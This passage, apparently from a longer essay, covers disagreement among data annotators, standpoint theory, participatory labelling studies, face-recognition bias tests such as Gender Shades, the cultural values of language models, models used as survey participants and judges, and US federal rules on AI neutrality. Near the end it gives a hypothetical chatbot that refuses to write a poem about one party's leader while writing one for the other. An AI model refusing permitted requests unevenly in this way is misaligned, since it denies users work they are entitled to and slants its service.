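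People's backgrounds make little difference to how well they do a routine task, so who does the labeling matters less there. When experts agree for good reasons, a chatbot that gave every view equal space would exaggerate the support for outlying views.

Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue that disagreement matters beyond questions of taste or morality, which is not the common view. Doctors disagree about how to label medical data, and their disagreement can be a sign that a system trained on those labels deserves less trust. A record of who disagreed is useful even if the company settles on one label.

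This is right, but the proper response to disagreement depends on whether people differ about facts or about values. The word "harmful" often covers both. The example of 100 annotators could describe three quite different situations:

- The 20 know that a phrase in the joke is a slur, and most of the 80 have never heard it used that way. The label should be "harmful" because the smaller group is better informed, and it would be just as right if the group made up 5% of the annotators.
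- The text is a correct notice about a vaccine instead of a joke, and a false rumour about the vaccine has spread among the 20. The label should be "harmless", and equal weighting would introduce an error.
- Everyone understands the joke and agrees about whom it would hurt, but they differ about how much teasing is acceptable. No evidence will settle this, so the company has to choose whose values to follow or let the chatbot adapt to each user.

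The votes are the same in all three cases, so the company can't tell them apart with any rule for counting votes. It has to find out why people disagreed.

This difficulty arises in DICES, where Google's safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations. Their label differed from the majority's in 34% of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The questions covered false information as well as bias and political controversy. If the dispute was about whether a medical claim was false, somebody should have checked the evidence. If it was about whether a conversation broke Google's rules, the experts probably knew best, since they define the guidelines. But they have no special authority over how much political controversy a chatbot should engage in. The 34% figure combines all these kinds of dispute,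 so it does not show that either side was usually right.

Averaging can also be a poor way to settle disputes about values. A condolence that is part religious and part secular may comfort nobody. A pharmacist, whatever her background, should decide a factual question such as the safe dose of a drug, because a hundred people who have never heard of the drug will not find the answer by voting, however varied they are.

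Fazelpour and Fleisher accept standpoint theory but warn companies against using demographic groups as a substitute for it. Hiring more women to label insults aimed at women will not necessarily bring in people who have thought hard about the subject. They recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations instead. Annotators are then more likely to know the subject, but leaders can overlook some of the people they speak for.

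### Asking annotators for their reasons

Fazelpour and Fleisher also want annotators to explain their judgments and, where possible, to discuss them. Two groups of researchers have recently tried versions of this.

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 online workers to examine how their own backgrounds affected their labels, much as Harding asks researchers to examine their own assumptions to achieve strong objectivity. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a skin product. Finally, they marked the passages that had influenced them, linked each to parts of their identity, and explained the link. Five workers gave longer interviews afterwards.

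Different parts of a person's identity mattered for different texts. One Black woman referred to her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and to her ethnicity when she criticised the skin product. Another woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it required native English, which would exclude bilingual people who spoke it perfectly. The skin advertisement's phrase about "flawless fairness" made a third woman feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while a fourth took it as an insult to her looks. A company with only these last two women's ratings would not know that neither was really judging whether the text was fair to people.

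The method can also mislead. Arzberger and colleagues told people to think about their identities, then immediately asked them for theories about their own minds, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had avoided doing. A worker may sincerely say that her gender shaped a judgment she would have made anyway. One woman's explanation was mostly about income, but she labelled it "gender". No comparison group rated the texts without these questions, so the study cannot show how much the questions changed anyone's judgment.

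The questions also had drawbacks. Some workers found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to write about their privileges, and others answered in a word or two. The task took 32 minutes on average for two texts. At that pace, the comparisons in Community Alignment would take more than 60,000 hours. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for difficult or high-stakes cases.

Gao and colleagues let annotators change the labelling task. They wanted to label how newspapers report feminicide, the killing of women because they are women. Between December 2024 and October 2025, they worked with 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries. The organisers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices, and the participants tried it on real articles in small groups, argued about it and revised it.

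The participants found problems that the organisers had missed. They added to the list the use of the passive voice to excuse a killer. The list's example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", had become "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase that people have long used to excuse such murders. One group found six more things to mark in an article that the organisers had already labelled.

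The participants could not agree on one list for the whole world. They disagreed about whether a report should give the exact place of a crime. Naming a victim can honour her in one country and break a taboo about the dead in another. Gao and colleagues therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, could reach what the organisers call a "tactical consensus", a working agreement for a particular purpose and place. The English speakers, from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found this much harder.

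Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even the Spanish speakers' agreement was easier to reach because the participants shared feminist commitments. An editor who thought readers were entitled to every detail might have objected to parts of the list. The organisers openly wanted a feminist standard, so this need not be a defect, but a company could not present the resulting labels as everyone's view of good journalism.

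The project was also slow and fairly small. After the workshops, 28 people labeled an average of about 15 articles each. Gao and colleagues have not yet shown that a system trained on these labels would do better than one trained on ordinary labels. One participant hoped that people would learn so much from making the dataset that they would not need the AI system.

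## Who evaluates AI and against which standard

Annotators' judgments help train a chatbot, and somebody also has to judge whether the finished chatbot is good. Its score depends on which cases the company tests, which groups of users the company reports separately, who marks the answers, and how much each case counts.

Suppose a health service is choosing between two chatbots. Chatbot A answers 95% of English questions and 60% of Swahili questions correctly, while chatbot B answers 88% and 85%. If nine-tenths of the test questions are in English and the rest in Swahili, A scores 91.5% overall and B scores 87.7%. If half are in Swahili, A scores 77.5% and B scores 86.5%. A clinic in London might reasonably want the first mixture and a clinic in Nairobi the second, but someone who sees only the overall score cannot tell which mixture was used. An overall score can also hide disagreement among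 the people who marked the answers. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn against hiding such disagreement in evaluation as well as in labelling.

### Gender Shades

In the mid-2010s Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT's Media Lab, was using face-tracking software for a project. The software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Its makers had missed this fault, and she wrote her 2017 master's thesis on how to measure faults of this kind.

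A year later, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classification programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Unlike face recognition programs, which compare photographs to identify someone, these programs guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's.

Existing sets of test faces were of little use for this. The US government had built one, IJB-A, to be geographically diverse, but 59.4% of its 500 people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments had many women. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". They used skin type instead of race because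 racial categories differ between countries and each includes people with many different skin tones.

The programs guessed wrong at these rates:

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised its program as almost 94% accurate. That overall figure hides the problem because it weights each group by its share of the test faces:

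0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3%.

If the mixture of people matched the government set and each group's error rate stayed the same, the overall error rate would fall to about 2.2%, although the program would be no better. Reporting results by sex alone would have helped only partly, since the error rate for all women was 10.7%, about half the rate for darker-skinned women.

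Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, because the European parliaments' pictures were generally sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa's parliament, which had consistent pictures and the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's program got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there wrong and made no mistakes with anyone else. The comparison is a little weak because it included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but it suggests that photo quality probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

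The cause remained uncertain. The programs may have had trouble with dark skin itself, or with face shapes and hairstyles that were rare in their training data, which the companies had not described. The Chinese program did very well with darker-skinned men but almost as badly as IBM's with darker-skinned women, so developing a program outside the West did not prevent the problem.

### Later tests and face recognition today

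In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. It was about 31% at Amazon and 23% at Kairos, a smaller company, neither of which the original test had covered. Publishing the results by group probably pushed the first three companies to act, though by then they also knew which faces the researchers would use.

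Also in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when both were of African or East Asian descent as when both were white. Several algorithms from China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training matter. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps between groups.

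Face recognition has since become far more accurate, but NIST has continued to find that false matches are more common for some groups than for others. Even a tiny rate can matter in a police search. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair in a million, a search of ten million photographs will turn up about ten innocent people, or about a hundred at ten times that rate. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false match, and other cases followed. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition that year, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's sex. Keyes and Creel argued that some people have good reasons not to want the police to recognise them at all, so closing the gap in accuracy would not satisfy everyone.

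### Which people language models resemble

Researchers evaluate a chatbot's opinion of divorce by asking whose opinions it resembles, because it can't be marked right or wrong the way a guess about a photograph can. Most use the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and morals.

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, who had helped to coin the acronym WEIRD, compared a GPT model's answers with people's. The comparison included tests of reasoning, such as asking which two of three things belong together. Given a rabbit, a dog and a carrot, someone who sorts by category pairs the two animals, while someone who sorts by relationship pairs the rabbit with the carrot. The model most resembled people from WEIRD societies, and the resemblance fell as cultural distance from those societies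 grew. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted statistically for about half the variation in resemblance.

A newer paper, *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), reports similar results. It places models on a well-known map that arranges countries by their survey answers. When models were asked to answer as a "typical person", they landed among the Catholic countries of Europe, although most people live in Asia. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country helped only partly.

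A model's country of origin seems to have little effect on the values it expresses. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares Chinese and American models with Chinese and American people on questionnaires about morals and values. Its estimates of the effect of a model's origin include 0.004 and 0.008, on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. These effects are statistically detectable but tiny, and as the title indicates, American values persist in the Chinese models. Employing Chinese engineers evidently does not by itself give a model Chinese values.

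"Western" is not one population either. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models' answers with those of European Social Survey respondents in 30 countries. The country respondents lived in explained a relatively large part of the variation in how closely the models matched them, and demographic differences between countries, such as age and sex, did not account for this.

Models also contain more information about other cultures than their usual answers suggest. *The Culture Within* (2026) measures how similarly models represent different countries internally and compares this with how similarly people in those countries answered the World Values Survey. Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, while geographical distance alone had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey. So a model may give a European answer by default even though it has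 learned much about how Kenyans or Koreans would answer differently.

### What a survey can measure

A country's average answer can differ from the answer of everyone who lives there. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) scores answers to 19 moral questions from −1, "never justifiable", to 1, "always justifiable", and averages them for each of 55 countries. If half a country chose −1 on divorce and half chose 1, the average would be 0, and a model that always answered 0 would appear to match that country perfectly. The paper acknowledges that averaging can hide minority views. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) likewise describes the survey as representing a country's mainstream views rather than all of them.

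A survey question is also an odd way to test how a chatbot behaves. Users are more likely to ask it what to say to a brother who is getting divorced than to ask it to rate divorce on a scale, and its advice may not match its rating. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers to everyday requests, and they too found that models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes this finding more believable.

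But a model that matched every population would not necessarily be better. The World Values Survey also includes a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. A company could want its chatbot to report accurately how many people in each country say yes, without wanting it to give that answer itself at the same rate. Researchers can use the survey to find out whom a model resembles, but someone still has to decide which resemblances are desirable.

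### Models as research participants

Some researchers have proposed replacing survey participants with language models, which are cheap and don't tire. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how well this works for 16 American groups defined by race, sex, age or disability. They recruited 3,200 people, some of whom answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered "from the perspective of" each group 100 times. The researchers checked whether the models' answers were more like those of the group's own members or those of outsiders imitating them.

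When models were asked what it is like to belong to the group, their answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to those of the imitators in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models, each with six measures of similarity). For non-binary people, it was 16 of 24. When GPT-4 gave a visually impaired person's views on immigration, it said that it could not fully see the crowds at the border, which someone with impaired vision would be unlikely to mention.

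The result was most consistent for white people, at 23 of 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that white Americans seldom mention their own race, so text that mentions it often comes from others. Other people often write about disabled people, which could produce the same result. If outsiders often write the text that names a group, models should do better when a prompt implies the group without naming it, and they often did. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man" usually brought the answers closer to what Black men had written.

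The models' answers were also too alike. For each question, people could be sorted into five categories, but 100 answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Making the model choose words more randomly did not solve this, because its answers became nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn to predict text, which they say favours the likeliest answer. This can't be the whole explanation. If 70% of people answer yes, a model that gives "yes" a probability q has an average penalty in training of

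−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q is exactly 0.7. A perfect predictor would therefore be as varied as the people it learned from. The later tuning on annotators' preferences, which can turn a small majority into near unanimity, is a likelier cause, and Wang and colleagues suspect it too in the case of the GPT models.

They ran the models in the summer of 2023, and today's are far more capable. But *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* still finds models' answers much more concentrated than people's, so the lack of variety has lasted. It is less clear whether newer models still sound like outsiders.

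When models labeled text, for example as toxic or not, Wang and colleagues found no such tendency to sound like outsiders, because naming an identity changed the answers very little. They think a model could be acceptable for this task when hiring people would cost too much. They object most strongly to letting a model describe what a group's life is like, because the group's members then lose the chance to speak for themselves.

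### Models as judges

Companies now often use one model to grade another's answers, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) worry about scientists using AI as a judge, which they call an Arbiter, and as a replacement for human participants, which they call a Surrogate. Scientists hope that an Arbiter will have no standpoint and that a Surrogate can represent every standpoint. Messeri and Crockett call both beliefs an "illusion of objectivity", because a model has absorbed the outlook of its developers and training data.

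In experiments, people trust AI more on tasks that seem objective. Scientific work seems very objective, so Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists may examine a model's judgment less carefully than a colleague's. They also fear that science, which has only recently begun to include more kinds of people, will become uniform again without anyone noticing. They use Harding's term "weak objectivity" for cases where researchers fail to recognise that they have a standpoint.

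Messeri and Crockett accept that human reviewers are biased too, and a model might well be fairer than a particular reviewer with a grudge. But a journal's reviewers have different biases, which can offset one another. If one model judges every paper, nothing offsets its mistakes, and a second model may share many of them.

Messeri and Crockett have stronger evidence for their claims about trust than for their prediction about what will happen to science. Their case for the value of mixed teams also rests partly on citation counts, which measure attention rather than truth. Their worry matters most where the judge decides which questions are interesting, and least where others can check an answer independently, as with a mathematical proof.

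### The US demand for neutrality

Another response to a slanted model is to demand that it have no slant. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, published as the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which restricts the language models that federal agencies may buy. It sets two requirements:

- "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
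- "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures. It attributes these changes to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it calls an existential threat to reliable AI.

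There is some evidence of a political slant in AI models. SUN MEDIA's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, describes a Washington Post analysis of AI answers on about 29 sensitive subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time, both sides 47% of the time, and never a purely right-leaning view. GPT-5.5 leaned left on almost every question. These figures depend on which subjects the newspaper chose and who decided what counts as left.

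The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for documents about a model and for a way to report answers that break the rules. It also lets them ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of matching prompts on political subjects. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

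The principles proved hard to turn into a contract. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. A software industry group argued that models produce probable answers and can't guarantee perfect accuracy. The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause leaves out the ban on partisan judgments and asks contractors only for "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

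In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, said she did not know exactly what that phrase means. She feared that officials could use it to reject companies whose content they disliked. The order remains in force. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language.

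### Two ideas of objectivity

The order and Harding's strong objectivity come from opposite political camps, but they start from a similar complaint. A small group of engineers writes instructions that shape what millions of people read. Users did not choose these engineers and often cannot see the instructions. If the engineers treat their own politics as common sense, they perform what Haraway called the god trick. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions and specifications, so that others can see where its judgments come from. Haraway would have little reason to object to this disclosure. Harding, who thought that evidence can refute a claim, would have agreed that a picture of an eighteenth-century American president as a Black woman is inaccurate from every standpoint.

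The two ideas differ most over unintended errors. The order forbids judgments that developers encode "intentionally". As far as anyone knows, no engineer at Microsoft or IBM meant to misclassify darker-skinned women, so their programs would not have violated that rule. Harding designed strong objectivity for such cases, because good intentions do not protect people from an assumption that all their colleagues share. The order's demand for accuracy could also cover these errors, but only if someone thinks to measure them.

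The order makes this harder by classing certain ideas as ideology in advance. These include "unconscious bias" and "intersectionality", the idea that sex and race can combine to produce effects that neither has alone. Buolamwini and Gebru tested such a combination and found a factual error rate of up to 34.7%. An official who treated intersectionality as dogma might never ask for that error rate, and would then fail the order's own standard of truth-seeking. The Office of Management and Budget was more even-handed when it restated the neutrality principle, dropping the words "such as DEI".

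Harding's approach is also incomplete, because it does not settle whose lives to start from. A conservative engineer in a mostly liberal company may notice assumptions that her colleagues miss. A standpoint theorist could reply that being outnumbered at work is not oppression, but that distinction hardly matters if the aim is to find hidden assumptions. Longino's theory would readily include the engineer.

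The matching prompts that the guidance recommends show why an evaluator needs to draw on both ideas. If a chatbot writes a flattering poem about one party's leader and refuses to write one about the other's, it has treated two similar requests differently. But if one prompt asks for evidence that a vaccine is safe and the other for evidence that it causes autism, equally supportive answers would mislead people. Somebody has to decide which pairs should get equally supportive answers. People with opposed politics, and people whom earlier systems have failed, are likely to propose different pairs. For the factual pairs, evaluators can then use evidence to determine which answers are right.
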